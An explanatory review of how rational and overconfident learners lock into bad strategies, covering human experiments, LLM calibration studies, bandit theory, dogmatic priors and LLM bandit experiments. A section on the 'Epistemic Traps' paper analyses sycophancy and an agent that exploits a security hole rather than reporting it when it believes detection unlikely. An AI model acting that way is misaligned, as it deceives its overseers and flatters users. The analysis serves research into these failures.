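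The spiral is more likely when the best action depends much more on the outside condition than on ability, or when higher ability and a better outside condition call for opposite adjustments. In delegation, for example, a person should hand over less work if they are more able, but more work if their teammate is more able. An agent that overrates itself and underrates its teammate therefore has two wrong reasons to keep too much of the work. Some systems have one language model delegate tasks to others, but whether such a system enters the spiral depends on whether the delegating model's estimate of its own ability persists after it fails.

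### Tests with people

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, based a guessing game on the model and ran it at the University of Bonn. Their 171 participants, all men and mostly students, took an IQ test and estimated their rank. They then had four attempts in each round to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10.

After each guess, the player saw a score that rose with his true rank on the IQ test and with the hidden number, and fell with the distance between his guess and that number. His rank stood for *a*, the hidden number for φ, and his guess for *e*. The players never learned their true rank during the game. The researchers gave them tables showing the score for every combination of rank, number and guess, to make arithmetic mistakes less likely.

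Seventy-nine participants had overestimated their rank, by about 29 percentile points on average. The researchers had advised everyone to start with a guess of 0. The overconfident participants' next three guesses averaged 3.7, 4.2 and 4.5 below the hidden number. Their guesses moved further from that number as they received more feedback, though the last change was too small to rule out chance.

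Another 79 players had underestimated their rank. Their guesses were 3.1 too high after the first feedback, then 1.7 and 1.6 too high. The theory predicts this large overshoot and subsequent correction for underconfident players. The 13 players who had estimated their rank accurately stayed close to the hidden number.

In half of the rounds, the scores after the second and third guesses were still based on the first guess, so they contained no new information. In these rounds, the overconfident players' guesses stopped drifting downwards after the second guess. The same people played both kinds of round, so differences in intelligence or repeated guessing alone can't easily explain the drift. Feedback on the players' own guesses seems to have caused it.

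The drift was about 40% smaller than the theory predicts, probably because some players revised their opinion of themselves, which the theory doesn't allow. By the end, the average overestimate in the overconfident group had fallen from 29 to about 17 percentile points, and 18% of the group estimated their rank correctly.

Götte and Kozakiewicz also tested whether pride was responsible. In a second version, the score depended on a stranger's IQ rank, which the player had to estimate instead of his own. Players who overrated the stranger were also misled about the hidden number, but their last guesses were about 1.1 closer to it than those of players who overrated themselves. They were also more likely to correct their estimate of the rank, and 27% reached the right one. Pride apparently makes the error more persistent, but a wrong belief can start the process without it, so the theory can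 apply to an artificial agent that has nothing like self-esteem.

#### An experiment that fits less well

Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, found the false pessimism but not the extra harm that should come from acting on it. In an online experiment, 128 people recommended investments in a project over 1,000 periods. Profit depended on their rank in an IQ test, the project's unknown quality and the amount invested. The best investment equaled the project's quality, on a scale from 0 to 100.

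Following the theory, Özyılmaz counted participants as overconfident only if they gave zero probability to their true rank and to every lower rank. Forty-two participants met this definition. An on-screen report showed everyone the project's expected quality for each possible rank, so participants didn't have to do the Bayesian arithmetic themselves.

The overconfident participants first invested too much. Near the end, they were underinvesting by about 10 points relative to the other participants. Those whose beliefs allowed for their true rank stayed near the right amount on average.

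To test the spiral, Özyılmaz gave one group feedback from their own investments and another group feedback from a fixed investment of 100. The theory predicts that overconfident participants will do worse when the feedback comes from their own investments. By the last decision, overconfident participants in the two groups were about equally far from the right amount, and the small difference between them was in the opposite direction from the prediction.

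Özyılmaz suggests that feedback made participants less certain about themselves. After 1,000 periods, 22% of the overconfident participants gave some probability to their true rank. Self-estimates also seemed to improve more when people saw the results of their own investments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A small sample is at least as good an explanation. Suppose a participant's ability score is 40, he is certain it is 60, and the project's quality is 50. If his investment is fixed at 100, he should come to believe that the quality is 43.75. If he chooses his own investments, he should end up believing it is 40. The spiral would lower his investment by less than 4 points, which is smaller than the standard error of the estimated difference, 4.7. The theory predicts a larger effect for people who overrate themselves by more, but an experiment with 42 overconfident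 participants could easily miss the effect.

Both experiments support the claim that overconfidence makes people too pessimistic about something else. The evidence that people's own reactions deepen this pessimism comes mainly from Bonn. People correct themselves more than the model allows, so its extreme results, such as losing four times the original error, are better treated as possibilities than as forecasts.

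### Do language models overrate themselves?

A language model could enter the spiral only if it overrated itself and kept doing so after failures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) and *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models forecast their own success. Both provide evidence about overconfidence, the spiral's main requirement. Neither tests the full spiral, because neither gives a model a hidden condition to learn about and an action that should match it.

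Barkan and colleagues first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model's estimates were too high on average, though most models predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Overconfidence decreased across successive Claude models as they became more capable, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

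#### Learning from failed contracts

In Barkan and colleagues' second experiment, a model received nine contracts, one at a time. It could decline a contract, or accept it and try to solve a programming task, earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure. The tasks were chosen so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that thought it had a 70% chance of success each time would expect to gain 40 cents per contract, and would make the same error each time.

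The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the context, so models could learn from them, but some learned much more than others. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or the share of contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer contracts after its failures, reached the ideal acceptance rate of about 50% by the fifth contract, and earned more as a result, though it got no better at recognising which tasks it could solve.

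Even the models that improved remained overconfident. They had failed half of the tasks they could see in their own record, but still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 most resembles the agent in the theory, since repeated failure barely changed its estimate of its chances.

The models' choices were roughly rational, given the probabilities they reported and some reluctance to take risks. Their decisions were poor mostly because those probabilities were wrong. The overconfident agent in the theory goes wrong in the same way.

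This interpretation is uncertain because a model's reported confidence may differ from whatever guides its choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reported confidence fell only a little, while its acceptance rate fell a lot. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, but a model that had become less confident than it reported would behave the same way. Barkan and colleagues do find that reported confidence strongly predicts whether a model accepts a contract, so the reports are at least informative.

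It is also unclear whether the models overrated their ability or underrated the difficulty of the tasks, because a forecast of success combines the two. The contracts didn't test which of these beliefs a model gives up after a failure, which is the important question for the spiral.

#### Confidence during longer tasks

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems that required many tool calls. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, even as they learned more about each problem. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

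The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on problems they went on to fail. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no better at forecasting than those that didn't. Barkan and colleagues had turned this reasoning off in the other two experiments because a model could have used it to solve the task before making its forecast. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better calibrated.

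#### Judging finished work

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models from late 2025 on 100 harder software tasks. For each task, one agent tried to write a patch (a set of changes to the code), and separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance that it would work. These separate agents were therefore forecasting the success of another agent of the same kind, from outside its run. The table shows their average estimates at different points, as percentages.

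| Model | Actual success | Before the attempt | A quarter of the way | Three quarters of the way | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 67 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 17 | 61 |

Every model's forecasts for finished patches were far too high. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap, predicting 77% success when only 22% of its patches worked. Its forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%.

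The models were also slightly better at telling successes from failures when they forecast before the attempt than when they reviewed the finished patch. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 for early forecasts and 0.55 for reviews, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT's scores were 0.62 and 0.58, and Gemini's were 0.53 and 0.51. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but seeing the finished work didn't improve any model's score.

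In one task, an agent had to add a dark mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the forecasting agent estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of the setting would be hard to know without an outside reference. After seeing the patch, the reviewing agent found the logic sound and estimated an 82% chance, but the patch failed. The plausible solution seems to have drawn the reviewing agent's attention away from the original problem.

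Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. Some of the difference may reflect real quality, since GPT's patches succeeded more often across the full set of tasks, but all of these estimates were too high. A model that overrates other agents' work as well as its own won't necessarily blame a teammate for a disappointing result, which is another reason not to assume that overconfident models will follow the spiral.

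Confidence usually fell during the attempt, unlike that of the Claude Sonnet models in the earlier study. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the agents in the earlier one were rating their own work in progress. The drop was about the same in successful and failed runs, so it wasn't a very useful sign of failure. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate three quarters of the way through was only 17%, lower than its real success rate. The average was 61% when reviewers rated the finished patches without having seen the work that led to them.

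## Can a rational learner settle on a bad strategy for good?

The overconfident agent starts out certain of something false about itself, but an agent can get stuck without that certainty. A rational agent here means one that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action those beliefs favour. It can still keep a bad strategy forever if it has too little data, if its hypotheses leave out the truth, or if its prior (the probabilities it starts with) makes every alternative look disastrous. Too little data is the most ordinary of these causes because it requires no mistake.

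### Giving up after a few failures

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two methods. The safe method always earns 0.5. The risky method earns 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. It works 70% of the time, but the agent doesn't know this and starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The agent is greedy, meaning it always picks the method it expects to earn more on the next try, and it picks the risky method when the two are tied.

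With this prior, after *s* successes and *f* failures, the agent expects the risky method to work with probability

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

This estimate starts at ½, so the agent tries the risky method. It continues as long as it has had at least as many successes as failures, and switches to the safe method as soon as failures are one ahead. It learns nothing about the risky method while using the safe one, so its estimate stays the same and it never switches back.

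Let x be the probability that failures ever get one ahead. The first try fails with probability 0.3, and the agent leaves at once. If the first try succeeds, failures have to catch up by one and then gain one more, and each of these steps has probability x. Therefore

x = 0.3 + 0.7x²,

which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. The smaller one applies, because a method that usually works has some chance of never falling behind. About 43% of agents thus abandon the better method for good and lose 0.2 per round on average. Most of them do so after a single try, since 30% of all agents fail the first time. (How early language models commit in practice is a matter for experiments.)

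These agents reason correctly. After the risky method fails once, Bayes' rule gives it an expected success rate of one third and still a 25% chance of being better than the safe method. The agent never finds out whether it is better, because a greedy policy ignores what the agent could learn from another try.

Economists call this incomplete learning, and the classic treatment is Michael Rothschild's, from 1974. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, cite his work among several studies in which agents who behave optimally still end up with wrong beliefs because experiments are costly.

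#### Why stopping can be optimal

An agent that plans ahead will sometimes give up some reward to gain information, but it may still be right to stop. Suppose a reward in the next round is worth γ (gamma) times as much to the agent as the same reward now. After one failure, trying the risky method again lowers the expected reward for that round by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

Assume, generously, that this one try would reveal the risky method's exact success rate. The risky method has a 1/4 chance of being better, and if it is, it is better by 1/6 on average. The information would therefore add an average of 1/24 to every later round, or γ/(1 − γ) × 1/24 in total. This exceeds the expected loss of 1/6 from the try only if γ is above 0.8. A less patient agent should quit after one failure, even though it knows it may be leaving the better method.

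More patient agents should try again after a failure, which makes lock-in rarer but still possible. By the same calculation, an agent with γ = 0.99 should quit after four straight failures at the latest, which happens to 0.8% of agents whose risky method works 70% of the time.

Whether settling on a bad strategy for good counts as a fault depends on the learner's goal. Jacko (2019) writes in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* that researchers in the tradition of Herbert Robbins put finding the better option, given unlimited time, ahead of the rewards lost while searching. Others let the discount factor or the number of remaining rounds set the balance between learning and collecting rewards. Quitting for good fails Robbins's standard, but it can be the best plan for an agent that discounts the future.

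#### The hot stove effect

The agents all err by underrating the risky method, because an agent that overrates it keeps using it and corrects the error, while one that underrates it stops using it and keeps its error. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one.

Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias appears even if a bad impression reduces later sampling without ending it. In his example, an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero, but only one more if they didn't. The learner's overall average then has an expected value of −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero. This happens because ten more samples shrink a first average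 of +1 to 1/6 on average, while one more sample shrinks a first average of −1 only to −2/3.

This milder bias fades if the learner keeps sampling, so it becomes lock-in only when the learner stops altogether. Denrell also finds that Bayesian learners, which give each sample its proper weight, avoid the bias on average, but most of them still end up too pessimistic.

The two methods above show how both can be true. Suppose that many agents each get a different risky method, with every success rate equally common. About 69% of the agents eventually quit, with an average estimate of 0.36. The other 31% never quit, and their estimates average 0.81 in the long run. The average across all agents is exactly 0.5, the same as at the start. No agent stays forever with a risky method that is worse than the safe one, but about 28% of those who quit have abandoned a risky method that was better.

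### When no hypothesis is right

More data would have rescued most of those agents, but it may not rescue an agent with a misspecified model. Such an agent can come to rest in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as the overconfident one did at action 5. Esponda and Pouzo define this state in general terms. For a single agent, the definition needs three ingredients:

- Q(y | a) is the true probability of result y after action a.
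- Q_θ(y | a) is the probability of that result according to hypothesis θ (theta).
- K(a, θ) = Σ Q(y | a) ln [Q(y | a) / Q_θ(y | a)], summed over all results y, measures how badly hypothesis θ fits the results of action a. It is zero for a perfect fit.

An action a* is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the agent can hold a belief that meets two conditions. First, a* has the highest expected payoff under that belief. Second, the belief gives probability only to the available hypotheses that best fit the data a* produces, which are those with the smallest K(a*, θ). Nash equilibrium, the more familiar idea from game theory, requires the belief to be true.

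The measure K comes from Bayes' rule. After t rounds, the odds of a hypothesis θ₂ against θ₁ are multiplied by roughly exp(−t[K(a, θ₂) − K(a, θ₁)]), so the worse-fitting hypothesis loses nearly all its probability. Only the results of the agent's own action count towards the fit, so the better-fitting hypothesis can be badly wrong about everything else. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind.

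#### The instructor who learns to criticise

In one of their examples, an instructor never stops trying both of the available options, praise and criticism. The instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches the student try again. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes the second performance equals the first, plus an effect of the feedback, plus noise.

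If an instructor honestly praises good performances and criticises bad ones, performance tends to improve after criticism and fall after praise, because the second performance tends to be closer to average. The best-fitting hypothesis is that criticism raises the next performance by 0.8 and praise lowers it by 0.8. The instructor therefore starts to criticise some good performances too, even though this harms their reputation.

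How much the instructor ends up criticising depends on the penalty for undeserved criticism. If the penalty is about 1.8 times the performance's score, the instructor ends up criticising everything below +1, which is 84% of all performances. By then, the apparent advantage of criticism over praise has grown from 1.6 to 1.8, because the instructor now praises only exceptional performances, which are followed by the largest drops.

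The instructor still praises 16% of the time and could continue for a million rounds without learning the truth. Esponda and Pouzo note that if the instructor's model allowed the first performance to carry over only partly, or not at all, the instructor would correctly learn that nothing carries over and that feedback has no effect.

#### A wrong model can also keep an agent moving

In another of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Real demand is 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price earns 20. The seller assumes that demand falls in a straight line and considers only certain slopes, none of which matches real demand at both prices.

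Once the seller has charged 2 for long enough, its best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for earnings of 100. Charging 10 for a period then shows that this prediction is wrong, and 2 looks better again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges 10 one time in 36, so a false model can reduce an agent's earnings without trapping it in its worst option.

### Epistemic Traps and its evidence

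*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain why some faults of language models survive training. Its main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

The agent in their model either agrees with the user or offers a correction. Agreement wins approval with probability p_S, and correction with probability p_H. The agent wrongly assumes that these two probabilities add up to one, so it treats every success of agreement as evidence against correction. If it agrees a fraction π of the time, its best-fitting estimate of p_S is

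θ* = πp_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H),

and it prefers to agree whenever θ* is above ½.

Suppose correction wins approval 90% of the time and agreement 60%. An agent that always agrees learns θ* = 0.6, concludes that correction would succeed only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects learns θ* = 0.1 and keeps correcting. Both habits are equilibria, although correcting is much better. The agent favours agreement only if it agrees more than 80% of the time, so enough forced corrections would make it switch to correcting.

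Xu and colleagues work out what happens for every pair of probabilities. Leaving aside cases where one of them is exactly ½, there are four possibilities:

| Approval for agreement | Approval for correction | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Above ½ | Correction only |
| Above ½ | Below ½ | Agreement only |
| Above ½ | Above ½ | Either habit can last |
| Below ½ | Below ½ | Neither habit lasts, and the agent switches between them |

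Xu and colleagues conclude that training has to make agreement fail more often than it succeeds, as well as reward honesty more than agreement. This follows from their model, but the threshold of ½ comes entirely from the assumption that the two probabilities add up to one. An agent with a separate estimate for each action would only need to try both enough times. The paper's theorem about hallucination (confident false statements) is, as they say, the same theorem with the actions renamed, so it adds no independent support.

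#### An agent that can't imagine getting caught

A separate theorem concerns deception. An agent can report a security hole for a guaranteed 10 points, or exploit it for 100 points if nobody notices and −100 if somebody does. Exploiting scores higher on average than reporting only if the probability of getting caught is below 0.45. The agent can only estimate that probability within a fixed range.

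If the whole range is below 0.45, the agent exploits forever. With a range of 0 to 0.1 and a true probability of 0.9, it expects at least 80 points per attempt and receives −80 on average. Its estimate rises to 0.1, the top of its range, and stops there. If the whole range is above 0.45, the agent always reports, even if nobody would ever catch it.

The result is less definite when the range includes values on both sides of 0.45. If the true risk is high, honest reporting is an equilibrium but exploiting is not, because an agent that often exploits will discover the risk. Xu and colleagues still class exploiting as "rationalizable", meaning that some belief consistent with the agent's behaviour would justify it. They prove that long-run behaviour must be rationalizable, but not that every rationalizable behaviour will occur. An agent that remembers many attempts that went badly has no reason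 to hold the optimistic belief that would justify exploiting.

Xu and colleagues base a proposal for safer AI on the agents that always report. They suggest building systems that can't form the optimistic beliefs that would justify deception. The drawback is that such systems can't correct misplaced pessimism.

#### What the experiments test

Xu and colleagues tested both theorems on six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. A program then awarded a satisfaction score of 1 or 0 at random, with a fixed probability for each action. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the model could see only the last ten.

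The models' behaviour matched the table. They almost always corrected when only correction usually worked. When both actions usually worked, runs with the same probabilities ended very differently. The models switched most often when both actions usually failed.

A simpler rule, repeating an action after it succeeds and switching after it fails, would produce much the same pattern. An agent following it would stay longer with either action when both usually succeed and switch most often when both usually fail. This agent has no model of approval, so the results don't show that the language models assumed the two probabilities add up to one. The ten-step memory is another possible explanation. A model that has agreed ten times in a row has no result of a correction left in its memory, so it may be stuck for lack of data. Asking the models to predict how often the unused action would succeed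 would help separate these explanations, since a model that assumes the probabilities add up to one should predict 40% in the example above.

The deception experiment is weaker evidence than the paper claims. Xu and colleagues created the three kinds of agent through instructions. They told the overconfident one that it put the risk below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It then exploited nearly every time, even when it was certain to get caught. They told the pessimistic one that the risk was above 90% and that safety was its highest priority, and it almost never exploited. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment shows that a line in a prompt can make a model disregard dozens of failures, but not that models have such fixed beliefs without the prompt.

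The agent with the mixed range is more informative. It was told to estimate the risk from experience and keep the estimate between 0.1 and 0.6. It exploited less as the risk rose, but often still exploited some of the time even when the risk was above 0.45. Forgetting may explain part of this, because after ten honest reports in a row, the agent's context no longer contains any exploit attempts to learn from.

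The theory gives a possible mechanism for lock-in in language models. The experiments are compatible with this mechanism but don't establish that it operates in these models.

Poor results may never eliminate a wrong model when agents play against one another. In the framework of *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020), a model spreads if those who hold it earn more. A model that wrongly treats the outcome as depending only on one's own move can earn more than the correct model, because it leads its holder to act as if committed to a strategy, and opponents adjust to that.

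### A prior that forbids experiments

A wide enough set of hypotheses protects a learner from the instructor's mistake. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, restate the standard result that a Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the truth if the truth is among its hypotheses. But this convergence covers only what the learner observes, and the learner may never observe the results of actions it doesn't take.

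Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage this gap can do. They study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent that no computer could run. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. It can't have the instructor's problem in any computable world, because the true environment is among its hypotheses.

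It can still get stuck. Take any policy π that a program can carry out, however poor. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior, under which AIXI follows π for as long as it expects π to pay more than some small amount ε (epsilon). All values here are on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof has four steps:

1. Start with any prior of the usual kind, and let ξ (xi) be the average of all environments, weighted by that prior. Then define a special environment ν (nu), which behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it pays 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
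2. Form a new prior that gives ν a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2. It still includes every computable environment.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore never changes their relative weights, which stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.
4. Following π is worth more than ε, by assumption. Departing from it is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent follows π.

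With ε = 0.05, the agent assigns about 95% probability to hell if it departs from π, so it expects at most 0.048 from any departure. An agent that expects 0.06 from π will stay with it, even if another policy would earn close to 1. More experience under π doesn't weaken the agent's belief in hell, because that experience provides no evidence about what happens when it departs. The agent departs only if it expects almost nothing from π.

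Leike and Hutter describe such priors as "unlucky or adversarial" choices, and this one is designed specifically for π. The result does not show that typical agents have one. It matters because AIXI had served as a standard of ideal behaviour, and there is no agreed neutral prior that would exclude the bad cases. It also shows that acting makes the harm permanent. A system that only predicts a sequence receives the next item whatever it believes, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of extra errors.

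The agent's fear is sometimes reasonable, because some actions ruin everything that follows, and an agent can't learn which ones by trying them all.

### What Thompson sampling repairs

A well-known remedy is to let the agent sometimes act on hypotheses it considers unlikely. The biostatistician William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 as a way to use early results in allocating treatments. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. It later updates its beliefs and draws again.

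In the two-method example, an agent that has seen the risky method fail once gives a 25% probability to success rates above 0.5. A greedy agent never tries that method again. A Thompson sampler tries it with probability 25% in each round until it gets another result. The probability of trying it never falls to zero, so the sampler eventually learns that the method works 70% of the time. If the method really works only 30% of the time, each further try yields 0.2 fewer successes on average than the other method would, although the tries become rarer.

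The same method overcomes the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.05, the agent draws a world other than ν about 5% of the time and then acts optimally for that world. If it departs from π as a result and receives any reward, it has refuted ν for good.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of the agent's policy approaches that of the best policy. This holds if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, its regret (the total reward it has lost compared with the best policy) grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

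The condition about recovery is essential. Suppose ν is the true world and every departure from π leads to hell. A Thompson sampler will eventually draw another world, depart from π, and earn nothing from then on. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because it is compared with the best policy from its current position, and in hell that policy also earns nothing. More generally, Leike writes that exploration gives up immediate rewards and may lead the agent into traps from which it can't recover.

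Thompson sampling also doesn't help an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong in the same way. If the agent considers only risks between 0 and 0.1, every draw leads it to exploit.

### What would free the agent

The three kinds of lock-in look alike from outside, since in each case the agent repeats one strategy and ignores a better one. They respond to different remedies:

| Cause of lock-in | More trials | Wider set of hypotheses | Forced exploration |
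|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Helps, if the trials are of the abandoned option | No use, since the truth is already included | Helps |
| Misspecified model | Often no use | Helps, if the data can tell the hypotheses apart | Helps in some cases |
| Dogmatic prior | No use while the agent follows its policy | No use, since the truth is already included | Helps, unless the feared disaster is real |

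If the agent with too little data has to use the risky method ten times before it may choose greedily, its chance of abandoning the method for good falls from 43% to about 11%. A patient agent would run some of these trials without being forced to. Patience doesn't help an agent with the dogmatic prior, because that agent expects a single experiment to make it suffer forever, so somebody else has to force it to experiment.

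When an agent's model is misspecified, the effect of forced exploration depends on how the model is wrong. Forced exploration gets the sycophantic agent out of its bad strategy if it makes up more than a fifth of the agent's actions. It doesn't help the instructor, who already uses both kinds of feedback. It would help the overconfident agent only until that agent could choose freely again.

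## Do language-model agents commit too early or hold on too long?

An agent can end up with a bad strategy because it dropped a better one too soon, or because it ignored the bad one's failures. In records of real work, it is hard to tell either error from a failure to notice or explain what went wrong, so researchers study them in a much simpler task called the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines.

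### What a bandit experiment isolates

In each round, the agent chooses one of several options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. It sees the payoff at once, so it can't miss a failure, and it knows which option it chose. It only has to decide whether to use that option again or try another. The usual score is regret, which here means the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. An agent that spends 50 rounds on an option that pays 0.5 on average, when the best option pays 0.7, has a regret of 10.

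Average regret can hide runs that go badly wrong, so some researchers also count suffix failures. A run has a suffix failure at round *t* if the agent never chooses the best option from that round to the end. Counting these failures is a way to measure the incomplete learning described earlier, though a run of limited length can't show that the agent would never have returned to the best option. The count also doesn't distinguish agents that dropped the best option after bad luck from agents that never tried it.

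### Higher payoffs and more suffix failures

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, to play bandit games. Their main comparison used the 7B model and five options with noisy rewards. Each prompt listed how often the model had tried each option and the option's average reward, so the model didn't need to keep track of a long history. Training games lasted 50 rounds, and the 64 test games lasted 300 rounds each.

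One version of the model learned from worked examples of UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried. Three others were trained by reinforcement learning. One was rewarded with the payoffs themselves, one with the true average payoff of the option it chose, and one for agreeing with UCB's choice.

| Policy | Average payoff, first 50 rounds | Average payoff, 300 rounds | Best option's share of choices | Games with a suffix failure at round 150 |
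|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63% | 0 of 64 |
| Rewarded with payoffs | 0.81 | 1.01 | 80% | 3 of 64 |
| Rewarded with true averages | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81% | 4 of 64 |
| Trained on UCB examples | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 86% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 81% | 3 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 79% | 0 of 64 |
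| Plain greedy choice | 0.91 | 1.01 | 72% | 16 of 64 |

Training raised both the average payoff and the number of suffix failures. The untrained model kept returning to every option, so it never abandoned the best one, but it wasted many rounds on poor ones in every game. In most games, the trained models chose the best option either nearly all the time or hardly ever. An agent that picked the best option in 95% of rounds in nine games out of ten, and never in the tenth, would still pick it in 85.5% of rounds overall, compared with 63% for the untrained model.

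The counts are small. A difference of six failures to none is unlikely to be due to chance, but three to none could be, and no trained version is clearly worse than UCB.

Better evidence of a greedier strategy comes from the reasoning of the version rewarded for agreeing with UCB. The real algorithm scores each option as

average payoff + C√(ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the round, *n* is the number of times the agent has tried that option, and C is a constant. In 98% of its explanations, the model used

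average payoff + C√(ln(*n* + 1) / *n*).

The model's bonus leaves out the round number, so it doesn't grow while the agent ignores an option. These experiments use C = 0.5. Suppose the agent has tried one of two options twice, and that option's average is 0.7 below the other's. UCB's bonus for it rises from 0.61 at round 20 to 0.84 at round 300, and UCB tries it again around round 150. The model's bonus stays at 0.37, so the agent never tries the option again unless the other option's average falls.

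Chen and colleagues trace this to the reward. Late in a game, UCB mostly picks the option with the highest average, so a model can earn most of its reward by always picking that option. The short training games probably contributed, since committing to the wrong option loses little reward over 50 rounds.

### Choosing between two colleagues

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) turned the bandit problem into a delegation task. For 50 rounds, an agent passed simple arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%. The prompt included both peers' records and a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

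Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did 30 runs. The runs clustered at two extremes, where the model sent nearly all its questions to one peer, often B. The paper shows this in a histogram but doesn't give exact rates. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models across the success rates tested.

A follow-up with Qwen and success rates of 60% and 40% does give a rate. In half of the runs, the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. An agent that picked a peer at random at the start and never reconsidered would do equally badly. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt reduced the rate to 23%, and supplying the calculated scores reduced it to zero. The model could evidently act on the scores but often failed to work them out. (The paper's regret of 20 for the basic prompt can't come from 50 rounds, where the maximum is 10, so this test was either longer or scored differently.)

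Qwen often relied almost entirely on peer A even when A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%. An unlucky start could cause this. If B gets its first question wrong, its record is 0%, and a single correct answer keeps A's record above that for the rest of the run. A preference for the peer named first would have the same effect.

### Whether randomness produces exploration

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y, in 200 runs of 100 rounds for each condition. The models almost always visited X first.

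When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models still settled on one. At the least random setting, the models made at least 80% of their visits to one planet in 90–97% of runs, and they switched after only 3–9% of losses. They held on despite frequent losses, though the other planet was no better.

In a second condition, planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25%. At the same setting, the models chose X in 95–98% of rounds. But they tended to try X first, so this doesn't show whether they would have discovered that Y was better if it had been.

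The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 it takes the most probable token, and higher values give less probable ones more of a chance. They conclude that a higher temperature changes how the behaviour looks but leaves the rigid strategy in place. At temperature 2, for example, Gemini left its current planet after 51% of losses but also after 32% of wins, and chose the better planet only 65% of the time. Leaving a winning option this often is a poor way to learn. (Gemini's reported earnings of about 50 rewards don't fit these choices, which should have earned about 57.)

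Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the choices and found slow learning with almost no randomness. This explanation is doubtful because their estimates of how strictly choices follow learned values were at the upper limit the researchers had set. Even at that limit, if a win counts as 1, the fitted model would switch from an option valued at 0.25 to one valued at 0 about 22% of the time, but the language models switched much less often.

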